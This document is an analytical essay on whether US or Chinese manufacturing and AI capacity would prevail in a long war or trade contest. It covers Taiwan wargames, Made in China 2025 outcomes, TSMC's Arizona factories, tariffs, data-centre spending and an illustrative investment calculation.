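In the best-known public wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the United States ran out of its most useful missiles within a week. CSIS set the game in 2026, ran it 24 times with different assumptions, and published the results as *The First Battle of the Next War* in January 2023. In most runs, American, Japanese and Taiwanese forces stopped the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The United States typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks, including its whole stock of about 450 long-range anti-ship missiles.

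Most runs of the game assumed that Taiwan would resist, that American forces would join in quickly and that Japan would let them use its bases. The game covered only a few weeks and left out nuclear weapons, so it is good evidence about how quickly stocks might run down, but not about which country would win a long war. The result also depends on the stocks that existed then. The war with Iran has since used about a third of the JASSMs, which made up most of the missiles fired in the game. It used hardly any of the anti-ship missiles, but CSIS still expects that stock to shrink rapidly in a war with China.

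*Out of Ammo*, a Council on Foreign Relations study by Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026), argues that the United States lacks both the weapons and the industrial capacity to counter China's growing arsenal around Taiwan. The study considers what the Pentagon could do within two years, which rules out most new submarines, aircraft and advanced missiles because they take too long to build. It recommends "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap drones, sensors and simple missiles.

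Their study is a policy argument rather than a wargame, and Ukraine's experience may not apply easily to a war over Taiwan. A typical FPV drone flies 10 or 20 kilometres, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Drones that can cross it and damage a ship cost much more than $400. The American studies examine American stocks in far more detail than Chinese ones, so they can't show which side would run out first.

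China's lead in shipbuilding is even larger than its lead in drones. The US Office of Naval Intelligence estimated, in figures made public in 2023, that Chinese shipyards had a capacity of about 23 million tons and American yards less than 100,000 tons, a ratio of more than 200 to one. Most of that capacity builds merchant ships, which are much simpler than warships. The two navies are far closer in size. By 2024 the Chinese navy had more than 370 ships and submarines and the American navy slightly fewer than 300, but the American ships are larger on average.

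China's merchant shipyards could still repair damaged warships and build transports, which would help China replace its losses. But new warships take years to build, so they would arrive too late for a short war. Chinese yards are also on the coast, within range of American missiles. South Korea and Japan build most of the merchant ships that China doesn't, so the United States would have much more shipbuilding capacity if both countries helped it.

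### Why the length of the war matters

Liza Tobin, a former American official, argues in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025) that China's factories put it in a position to outproduce the United States in a long war. She notes that American arms makers rely on China for rare earths, electronics and some ingredients of explosives. AI does not remove this problem, because autonomous weapons also have to be manufactured, and they need motors, batteries and chips.

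Supporters of AI can reply that better software makes each weapon more effective. Suppose one country starts a war with 10,000 missiles and makes 100 a month, while its rival starts with 5,000 and makes 500 a month. The rival's total supply, including missiles already fired, catches up after about a year. If better AI makes the first country's missiles twice as effective, the rival needs more than four years to catch up, and if it makes them five times as effective, the rival never catches up.

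A fivefold gain is plausible for a cheap drone that usually misses, but not for an advanced missile that usually hits. The rival might also copy the AI. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so an advantage in software could disappear before an advantage in factories began to matter. The example also leaves out attacks on factories and assumes that each side can fire everything it has.

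Whether a war lasts long enough for wartime production to matter depends on the weapon. In Ukraine, a new drone can go from prototype to the front within weeks, so production matters almost immediately. A Tomahawk takes about three years from order to delivery, so a country could lose a two-year war before its first wartime order arrived, however large the factory. China's manufacturing strength would therefore affect its supply of drones and simple missiles first. Its supply of advanced weapons would depend mostly on what it had built before the war.

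AI might also shorten a war by disabling the enemy's industry through cyberattacks. Past cyberattacks offer little evidence that this would work. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainian customers, but engineers restored it within hours. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran installed more. AI that finds software flaws on its own could attack many more systems at once, and could strike again as fast as engineers repaired them. It would have to disrupt industry more than Allied bombing did in World War II, when Germany's aircraft output grew even while its cities were under attack. Defenders could also use the same AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

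A government that relied on AI to win quickly would be counting on a short war, as the attackers did in both world wars. If the war went on longer, the government would have to fight with whatever its factories could make.

### Deterrence and nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons weaken the comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies used their greater output to conquer Germany. A nuclear power facing conquest could destroy its enemy's cities, so neither the United States nor China could safely use a lead in production to conquer the other. Nuclear deterrence also does not require a large economy. North Korea, one of the poorest countries in Asia, probably has a few dozen warheads, and much richer countries are reluctant to attack it.

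AI would have to overcome the same obstacle to give a country a decisive advantage. It might help find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or disable the systems that control them, but it would need to work almost perfectly. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads by 2024. An attack that disabled 98% of them would leave at least 12. If China feared such an attack, it could build more warheads or prepare to launch them sooner, which would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

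Better AI or larger stocks of munitions might help the United States stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but pressing for total victory would increase the risk of nuclear war. In *Confronting Armageddon* (2024), CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a Taiwan wargame 15 times with nuclear weapons included. The pressure to use them was greatest when China's invasion was close to failing.

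Production and AI can still affect whether a war starts. Beijing is less likely to invade if it expects to lose in the first weeks, and that expectation depends mostly on weapons that already exist. CSIS describes the years until American weapons stocks recover as a "window of vulnerability", though it thinks China's lack of recent combat experience may help preserve deterrence. Factories would matter more in a limited war that neither side wanted to escalate, such as a long blockade of Taiwan. Such a war could last long enough for both countries to run short of imported parts, including the Taiwanese chips that American AI depends on.

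## How governments and investors act on the question, and with what results

Governments have to decide which goods to make at home before they know how fast AI will advance or whether a war will interrupt trade. China made the largest such decision in 2015, when it launched Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to catch up in ten industries and buy less from abroad. The plan's results are the best recent evidence on whether a government can build industries its country lacks.

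### Made in China 2025, sector by sector

An advisory body published more than 250 targets for the plan, many of them for shares of the domestic or world market. In *Made in China 2025*, Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025) compared the main targets with the results and judged that China broadly met its goals in about half the sectors. The table uses their figures.

| Sector | Target | Result |
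|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50% of the home market by 2020 | 16.6% in 2020, a forecast 30% for 2025 |
| Machine tools | 80% of the home market by 2025 | about 33% |
| Robots | 70% of the home market by 2025 | just over half |
| Electric and hybrid cars | 80% of the home market | about 91% in 2024 |
| Wind, solar and nuclear equipment | more than 80% of the home market by 2025 | met |
| Power transmission | more than 90% of the home market by 2025 | over 90% for the highest-voltage lines, 30–40% for advanced transformers |
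| Advanced ships | 50% of the world market by 2025 | 48% of orders for petroleum-gas carriers, 38% for natural-gas carriers |
| Trains | 40% of sales abroad by 2025 | 16% |
| Space | space station by 2020, Mars landing by 2021 | station finished in 2022, rover landed in 2021 |
| Airliners | 10% of the home market by 2025 | 7% |
| Jet engines | a Chinese engine in commercial use by 2025 | still in trials |
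| New medicines | 5–10 approved abroad by 2025 | seven approved in the United States |
| Medical devices | 70% of hospitals' advanced equipment | 26–52%, depending on the type |
| Farm machinery | 95% of the home market by 2025 | 90% in 2023, but only about 20% for advanced machines |
| New materials | 85–90% of the home market | too broad to measure |

Some of the failures were narrow. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that Chinese companies supplied 95% of the home market for farm machinery in 2025, though most advanced machines still came from abroad. Other failures matter more for AI. In 2023, Chinese companies supplied only 10% of the home market for photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers use to print circuits.

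In *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025) rated the same sectors on how much China still imports, how much it relies on foreign firms, how good its technology is, and how well its companies compete abroad. Only trains and power equipment got a "strong" rating on all four. Electric cars got "mixed" on all four, although Blaugher and colleagues found that China had hit every key target for them. The two studies also differ on trains, which were rated "strong" even though China missed its export target. It missed the target because the state trainmaker was busy at home, where the high-speed network more than doubled between 2015 and 2023.

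It is also uncertain how much credit the plan deserves. Chinese shipyards already delivered 36% of the world's tonnage in 2015, before the plan could have had any effect, and their share rose to 53% in 2024. Chinese companies also had more than 95% of China's wind turbine market by 2015. DJI already led the drone industry when the plan appeared, and the plan's goals for drones were vague.

### Why jet engines were harder than electric cars

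Electric cars had no established leader in 2015, so Chinese firms did not have to displace one. The government supported buyers as well as makers. Local governments bought electric buses and taxis, and drivers got tax exemptions and faster registration. From 2015 to 2019, only cars with Chinese batteries qualified for subsidies, which gave Chinese battery makers a protected market while they gained experience. The carmaker BYD sold about 69,000 electric and hybrid vehicles in 2015 and 4.3 million in 2024.

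The commercial aircraft market had very strong incumbents. State-owned COMAC planned to deliver the first C919, its rival to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737, in 2019. It delivered the plane in December 2022, according to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026), and had delivered 43 by the end of September 2026. COMAC has reported more than 1,000 orders. At its 2024 rate of 13 a year, it would need about 80 years to fill them.

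The C919 flies on engines from CFM International, an American and French venture. The Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A, had not yet flown on a C919 as of late 2025. The gas inside a jet engine is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades, so the blades need special alloys, coatings and tiny cooling channels. Engine makers must also prove to regulators and airlines that an engine will run safely for many thousands of hours. Blaugher and colleagues point out that China and many other countries make good military engines, but only three companies make engines for large airliners.

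That failure left COMAC dependent on Western engines and electronics, so a foreign government could still slow China's aircraft industry. CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* reports that the company's deliveries fell by 35% in 2026 as trade tensions limited its access to these parts.

Blaugher and colleagues find that China struggled where an industry needed huge investment up front, a few foreign firms guarded the know-how, customers trusted established brands, or progress came from basic research. It did well where technology was easier to obtain and firms could improve it on the factory floor. Advanced chips have most of the traits of the industries where China struggled. China's state-led investment in chips passed $150 billion by 2024, roughly three times what the CHIPS and Science Act set aside for American production, and its companies still could not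 match TSMC. Humanoid robots look more like electric cars, where China succeeded, since no company yet dominates robots and China already makes most of the parts. This record suggests that China has better prospects in robots than in AI processors.

### What China paid

*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that favouring particular industries costs China about 4% of GDP a year. The estimate covers cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land. China's GDP was about $18.7 trillion in 2024, so 4% would be around $750 billion.

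The policies also put workers and money in the wrong places. Subsidies led some industries to produce too much, while trade barriers and regulations held others back. Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that this misallocation lowered China's productivity by about 1.2%. If output fell in proportion, China would lose roughly $225 billion of goods and services a year.

*Do Industrial Policies Improve Efficiency?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about cheap loans. It used Chinese tax data from 2009 to 2020 and found that subsidised credit went mostly to industries with high profit margins. High margins can suggest that an industry has too little capital, because new investment there would earn more than elsewhere. The loans therefore corrected an imbalance, although they also kept some failing firms in business. In the paper's model, ending the loans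 would raise the productivity lost to misallocation in manufacturing from 2.9% to 5.5%.

Both results can be true. The IMF paper adds up several policies across the economy, while Chen and colleagues examine just one of them, and only in manufacturing. Their data also end in 2020, before the worst price wars in cars and solar panels. Lending that went to profitable industries in 2015 may have been going to crowded ones by 2025.

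Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in 2026, reports that industrial profitability in China has fallen to its lowest level in at least a decade. In an extreme case, the revenue of companies that make computer-controlled machine tools fell by 5.2% in 2024 and their profits by 76.6%. Companies with thin profits have less to spend on research, and firms in software, biotechnology and computer hardware have begun to cut their research spending.

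Propping up demand is expensive too. Subsidies and tax exemptions for car buyers reached 342 billion yuan, or about $48 billion, in 2025. Some of the extra sales came from people buying earlier than they would have, so the increase may not last.

USCC argues that adding up each industry's losses misses the main benefit, a shared base of suppliers, skills and laboratories that the next industry can use. BYD, for instance, began by making phone batteries. The firms that survive China's price wars are also usually strong competitors abroad. This benefit is real but hard to measure, and USCC doesn't estimate what private investors would have achieved with the same money. Boullenois and colleagues note that China's overall productivity growth stagnated during the decade of the plan.

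### The new five-year plan

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, issued in March 2026, concentrates on the areas where the earlier plan failed. It promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, advanced instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biological manufacturing. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, and treats it as infrastructure for every other industry.

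The plan also calls for China to preserve its established industries. Manufacturing is to retain a "reasonable proportion" of the economy, and steelmakers and chemical companies are to upgrade rather than close. For the first time, the plan includes the goal of enhancing the country's advantage in rare earths. It also calls for backup capacity in key industries in case foreign supplies stop.

China's government intends to create demand for technologies that few people would buy yet, such as humanoid robots and brain implants. State companies and public agencies will be among the first buyers, much as cities once bought electric buses. This approach worked for electric cars because they soon became good enough for ordinary drivers, but robots may take longer to reach that point.

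Rhodium Group doubts that Beijing can afford to support nearly every industry at once. Government revenue fell to 15.4% of GDP in 2025, and average grants to listed companies fell in 2024 for the first time since at least 2016. Beijing is responding by taking more control of bank lending and investment funds. State money made up 81% of the capital in private equity and venture funds in 2025, up from 65% in 2019. Even so, Rhodium Group expects China to outspend most other countries for at least five more years.

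### TSMC in Arizona

The United States passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 to bring chip factories back. The act's best result so far is TSMC's site in Phoenix. TSMC had learned from an earlier American factory, WaferTech, how hard it could be to make chips in the United States. WaferTech took four years to run normally, and SemiAnalysis reports that its profit margins stayed 20–25% below those in Taiwan on identical products.

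The Arizona chips have been better than many people expected. In October 2024, the head of TSMC's American business said that the plant's yield, the share of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than at similar plants in Taiwan, according to Fortune (2024). The first factory began volume production later that year, and the City of Phoenix describes its yields as comparable to Taiwan's. Both claims come from TSMC or its host city, but the company would have trouble selling chips to Apple and Nvidia if the claims were badly wrong.

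TSMC's chipmaking in Arizona is still years behind its chipmaking in Taiwan. The company began making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, while GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives a target of the second half of 2027 for Arizona. TSMC started work on a fifth Arizona factory on 4 December 2026 but has not said when it will open.

TSMC's finance chief told CNBC that construction costs for a chip factory are four to five times as high in the United States as in Taiwan, according to TrendForce. The gap in total cost is smaller because the machines inside cost about the same anywhere. Suppose a Taiwanese factory costs $20 billion, of which $4 billion is construction and $16 billion is machines. If construction were 4.5 times as expensive in the United States, the same factory would cost $34 billion there, or 70% more.

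TSMC can absorb this because its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The company expects its foreign factories to lower that margin by 2–3 percentage points at first and 3–4 later. Its American business already makes money. TrendForce cites income of about NT$31.5 billion, or roughly $1 billion, in the first half of 2026.

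The CHIPS Act award offered TSMC $6.6 billion in grants, up to $5 billion in loans and a 25% tax credit. At the time, TSMC planned to spend about $65 billion in Arizona, so the credit could have been worth up to $16 billion, far more than the grants. The company has since raised its planned spending to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the latest increase to a trade deal with Taiwan, while TSMC also cites customer demand. No one knows how much TSMC would have built without the subsidies.

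Other projects have gone less well. Intel hoped to open two factories in Ohio in 2025 but has postponed them until at least 2030. Processors made in Arizona have to go to Asia for assembly until new packaging plants open.

### Tariffs, government stakes and price floors

Tariffs protect some factories by making foreign goods more expensive, but they also raise costs for factories that use those goods. Federal Reserve economists Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce studied the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 and found that the industries most exposed to them lost jobs relative to others, because higher input costs and foreign retaliation outweighed the protection. President Trump imposed much broader tariffs in 2025, and factory employment fell that year. Interest rates and uncertainty may have contributed, and new factories take years to build, so data from 2025 alone is not enough to judge the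 tariffs' effect.

How much tariffs add to the cost of a data centre depends on which parts they cover. Suppose a $10 billion data centre contains $6 billion of chips and servers and $1 billion of metal and electrical equipment. A tariff that raises the price of the metal and electrical equipment by 30% adds $300 million, or 3%, to the total cost. One that raises the price of the chips and servers by 25% adds $1.5 billion, or 15%. The US government exempted most computers and chips from its country-by-country tariffs in April 2025, and it excluded chips for American data centres from a narrower tariff in January 2026. These exemptions helped AI companies but weakened the incentive to make servers in the United States.

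In August 2025 the government also converted $8.9 billion of support for Intel into a stake of about 10%. Intel's shares had more than doubled by the following January, which was good for taxpayers, but a share price reflects what investors hope for, including more government help. A better test of the policy is whether large customers choose Intel's factories over TSMC's. Ownership could tempt the government to favour Intel over better companies.

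The most promising measure for minerals is the price floor. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed the rare-earth producer MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years. The market price was then about $60. At that price, the guarantee would cost $50 a kilogram, or $150 million a year for 3,000 tonnes, but it costs nothing when the market price is above $110. The floor protects the company from the kind of price fall that bankrupted Molycorp. MP Materials does not expect to open its larger magnet factory until 2028, so it is too early to know whether the policy can replace many Chinese magnets.

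### Three ways to deal with dependence

A country that worries about relying on foreign suppliers can make everything itself, share the work with allies, or accept the dependence and make sure its suppliers depend on it too.

| Policy | Cost | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| National self-sufficiency | highest, because each country builds its own plants | four years or more for a chip factory, about eight for a mine | high prices and technology that falls behind |
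| Pooling supply with allies | lower, because members share plants and customers | immediate where allies already have factories, slow for new mines | a member refuses to sell or undercuts the others |
| Mutual dependence | lowest | immediate | one side escapes first, or a war breaks out anyway |

The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that making every major region self-sufficient in chips would take at least $1 trillion of extra investment and raise chip prices by 35–65%. The association represents American chip companies that sell worldwide, so it has reasons to oppose self-sufficiency. Even a much lower figure would cover only chips, which are one part of the AI supply chain. American technology companies could raise the money more easily than they could find the time and trained workers.

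Rhodium Group proposes a coalition that would exploit Chinese factories' need for foreign customers. Its members would set common security standards for networks and connected devices, which would keep out many Chinese products and leave more of the market to the members' own companies.

The members have a strong reason to try. Rhodium Group calculates that if Chinese competitors keep gaining at the current pace, they could take up to $650 billion of exports from the G7 countries by 2030, about 12% of the G7's manufacturing exports. So far, though, the G7 countries mostly act separately and sometimes subsidise plants that compete with each other. Another difficulty is that many businesses in the coalition would resist giving up cheap Chinese open-weight models that Washington cannot switch off.

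Mutual dependence discourages countries from cutting off trade only while both would suffer. If a halt to all trade would cut one country's output by 5% and the other's by 4%, both have a good reason to keep trading. If the second country then builds its own supplies and cuts its potential loss to 1%, it can threaten the first, even though the first has changed nothing. China has tried to create such an imbalance. In a 2020 speech quoted by USCC, Xi Jinping called for China to "tighten international production chains' dependence on China" as a deterrent, while China's plans reduced its reliance on others. The number of products for which China supplies more than half of world exports rose from 192 in 2021 to 315 in 2024.

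The 2025 truce suggests that mutual dependence can restrain both governments for a time. But it did not stop Washington from restricting rented AI chips in November 2026, and it would offer little protection in a war over Taiwan. A government could reasonably rely on it for now while building stockpiles and shared factories for the few inputs it cannot do without.

### Europe

Europe controls a chokepoint in lithography through ASML and has strong makers of machinery and electrical equipment, but it has few leading AI companies. In 2023, the European Union set a target of making 20% of the world's chips by 2030. Its auditors warned in 2025 that it would probably miss the target, citing a European Commission forecast of 11.7%. Intel cancelled plans for a large factory in Germany the same year, although the German government had offered it about €10 billion.

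Chinese competition makes the problem urgent for European factories. Chinese brands' share of the EU's electric car market rose from less than 1% to 8% in four years. According to NBC Connecticut, the European Chamber of Commerce in China said the country had missed several Made in China 2025 targets but was a direct competitor in many kinds of manufacturing. Europe could gain more than the United States from pooling, because it has valuable parts of the supply chain but cannot afford to duplicate the rest. In return, it would have to accept American influence over its supplies of AI.

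### What the two countries spend on data centres

The four biggest American data-centre builders planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, about 2% of American GDP. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly planned to spend about $23 billion that year, and Alibaba's three-year budget averages $18 billion a year. The four American companies planned to spend about 16 times as much as these two combined.

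That ratio leaves out Tencent, Huawei and China's state-owned telecom companies, so Rhodium Group's tenfold gap for 2025 is probably a fairer comparison. A dollar also buys different amounts in the two countries, because land, buildings and electricity are cheaper in China, while good AI chips are scarcer there and cost more relative to their performance.

The four companies' combined budget happens to be close to the roughly $750 billion China spends on industrial policy each year. The Chinese money supports thousands of firms in dozens of industries, and many of those firms will never repay it, while the American money is a concentrated bet by shareholders who expect a return.

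The American companies will need a great deal of revenue to justify the spending. If two-thirds of the $650 billion goes into chips and servers that last five years, that equipment will lose about $87 billion of value a year, and the companies must also pay for electricity and staff. The $87 billion covers only one year's purchases, and the companies plan to keep buying.

### Why the largest producer may earn little

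Chinese companies control at least 80% of every step in making solar panels, yet many of them lose money. LONGi, one of the largest, lost about 8.6 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in 2024. Blaugher and colleagues report that most Chinese makers of electric cars and batteries are unprofitable too.

Suppose a solar panel costs $80 in materials, power and wages, plus $20 for its share of the factory. A company needs $100 a panel to justify building the factory. Once the factory exists, the company is better off selling at any price above $80 than stopping work. If the industry can make twice as many panels as customers want, competition will push the price towards $80, and every company will lose up to $20 a panel. Normally the weakest companies would close and the price would recover, but in China local governments often keep them open to protect jobs and tax revenue.

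China may still benefit. Its households and data centres get cheap power, foreign competitors close, and Beijing gains influence over buyers who have no other supplier. Investors in the panel makers don't share in these gains. National strength can grow while shareholders' profits fall, so a fund that correctly predicts China's dominance of an industry can still lose money on it.

TSMC dominates its industry as thoroughly as the solar companies do theirs, but it earns huge margins. Few companies can copy its factories, and its customers would lose far more by waiting than by paying its prices. High profits and powerful chokepoints both come from being hard to replace, not from volume alone.

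### Why the best models may earn little too

Leading AI companies face a milder version of the solar problem. Suppose a company spends $10 billion to develop a model that is better than every cheap alternative for six months. It must earn nearly $1.7 billion a month above its running costs to recover the money in that time. If open-weight rivals catch up in three months, it must earn about $3.3 billion a month.

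The pressure on the leading developer is less severe in practice, because customers do not all leave when a rival catches up. They may have built their software around one model or trust its owner with their data. Rhodium Group finds that many companies now send routine work to cheap open-weight models and pay for a frontier model only when the work is difficult. The leader can charge high prices for the hardest tasks but little for the rest, so its profits depend on how much difficult work customers have.

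Chinese developers have not made much money from their low prices either. In an analysis cited by Rhodium Group, Chinese firms own four of the 100 AI products with the highest recurring revenue. Those four earn $447 million, or 1.2% of the $36.4 billion total. Chinese developers have undercut foreign competitors by as much as 90–97%, and customers in China are reluctant to pay for software. Many firms therefore look for buyers abroad. MiniMax earned 19% of its revenue outside China in 2023 and more than 70% in 2025.

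These firms might earn more by putting AI into cars, phones and appliances, which people are used to paying for. That would help only if the AI let them charge more, but Chinese carmakers are already in a price war.

### A worked decision

An investor who wants to profit from the contest has to guess what kind of future is coming as well as which country will lead. Three possible investments are makers of AI chips, makers of electrical equipment such as transformers, and Chinese robot companies. The numbers below are invented to show the reasoning and are not forecasts or advice.

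| Value of $100 after five years | Fast AI progress | Slow AI progress | Trade cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $300 | $80 | $40 |
| Electrical equipment | $180 | $130 | $110 |
| Chinese robot firms | $200 | $150 | $10 |

In this example, chipmakers do best if AI advances quickly, but they lose sales if it slows and lose factories or suppliers if trade stops. Grids need new equipment in every scenario. Robot firms gain from either kind of progress, but a foreign investor could lose nearly everything in a cut-off, as foreign owners of Russian shares did in 2022.

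The expected value is the sum of the three outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An investor who gives fast progress a 40% chance, slow progress 50% and a cut-off 10% would value the chipmakers at 0.4 × 300 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = $164.

| Invented beliefs (fast / slow / cut-off) | Chipmakers | Electrical equipment | Chinese robot firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 50% / 10% | **$164** | $148 | $156 |
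| 20% / 70% / 10% | $120 | $138 | **$146** |
| 20% / 50% / 30% | $112 | **$134** | $118 |

An investor's choice between chipmakers and robot firms depends on how likely they think fast AI progress is. If the chance of a trade cut-off is held at 10%, chipmakers are the better choice when the chance of fast progress is above about 35%. The choice between robot firms and electrical equipment makers depends on how likely the investor thinks a cut-off is. If the chance of fast progress is held at 20%, equipment makers are the better choice when the chance of a cut-off is above about 17%. Investors don't need to judge which country makes more goods, because that is already known.

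Expected values leave out how much an investor can afford to lose. Someone who cannot afford to lose more than half the money would choose electrical equipment under all three sets of beliefs. Expected values also depend on the price paid for the shares, so an investor needs to be right about something that other investors have got wrong. If most buyers already expect fast progress, chip shares will be expensive, and the $300 payoff might be only $220. The chipmakers' expected value under the first set of beliefs would then fall from $164 to $132, below both alternatives.

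### Who publishes the forecasts

Many people who write about the contest would profit if others agreed with them. Banks earn fees when companies borrow or sell shares to pay for data centres and mines. JPMorganChase, whose study found a meaningful American lead, announced a ten-year, $1.5 trillion plan in October 2025 to finance industries it considers vital to American security. The plan includes up to $10 billion of the bank's own investments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 predicted very fast AI progress, later founded a fund that invests based on that prediction.

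A bank or fund has little reason to publish evidence that would lower the value of what it sells or owns. Its forecasts may still be right, and people who believe a forecast ought to be willing to invest in it. But its figures for chips shipped or money spent, which others can check, are more trustworthy than its forecast of who will win.
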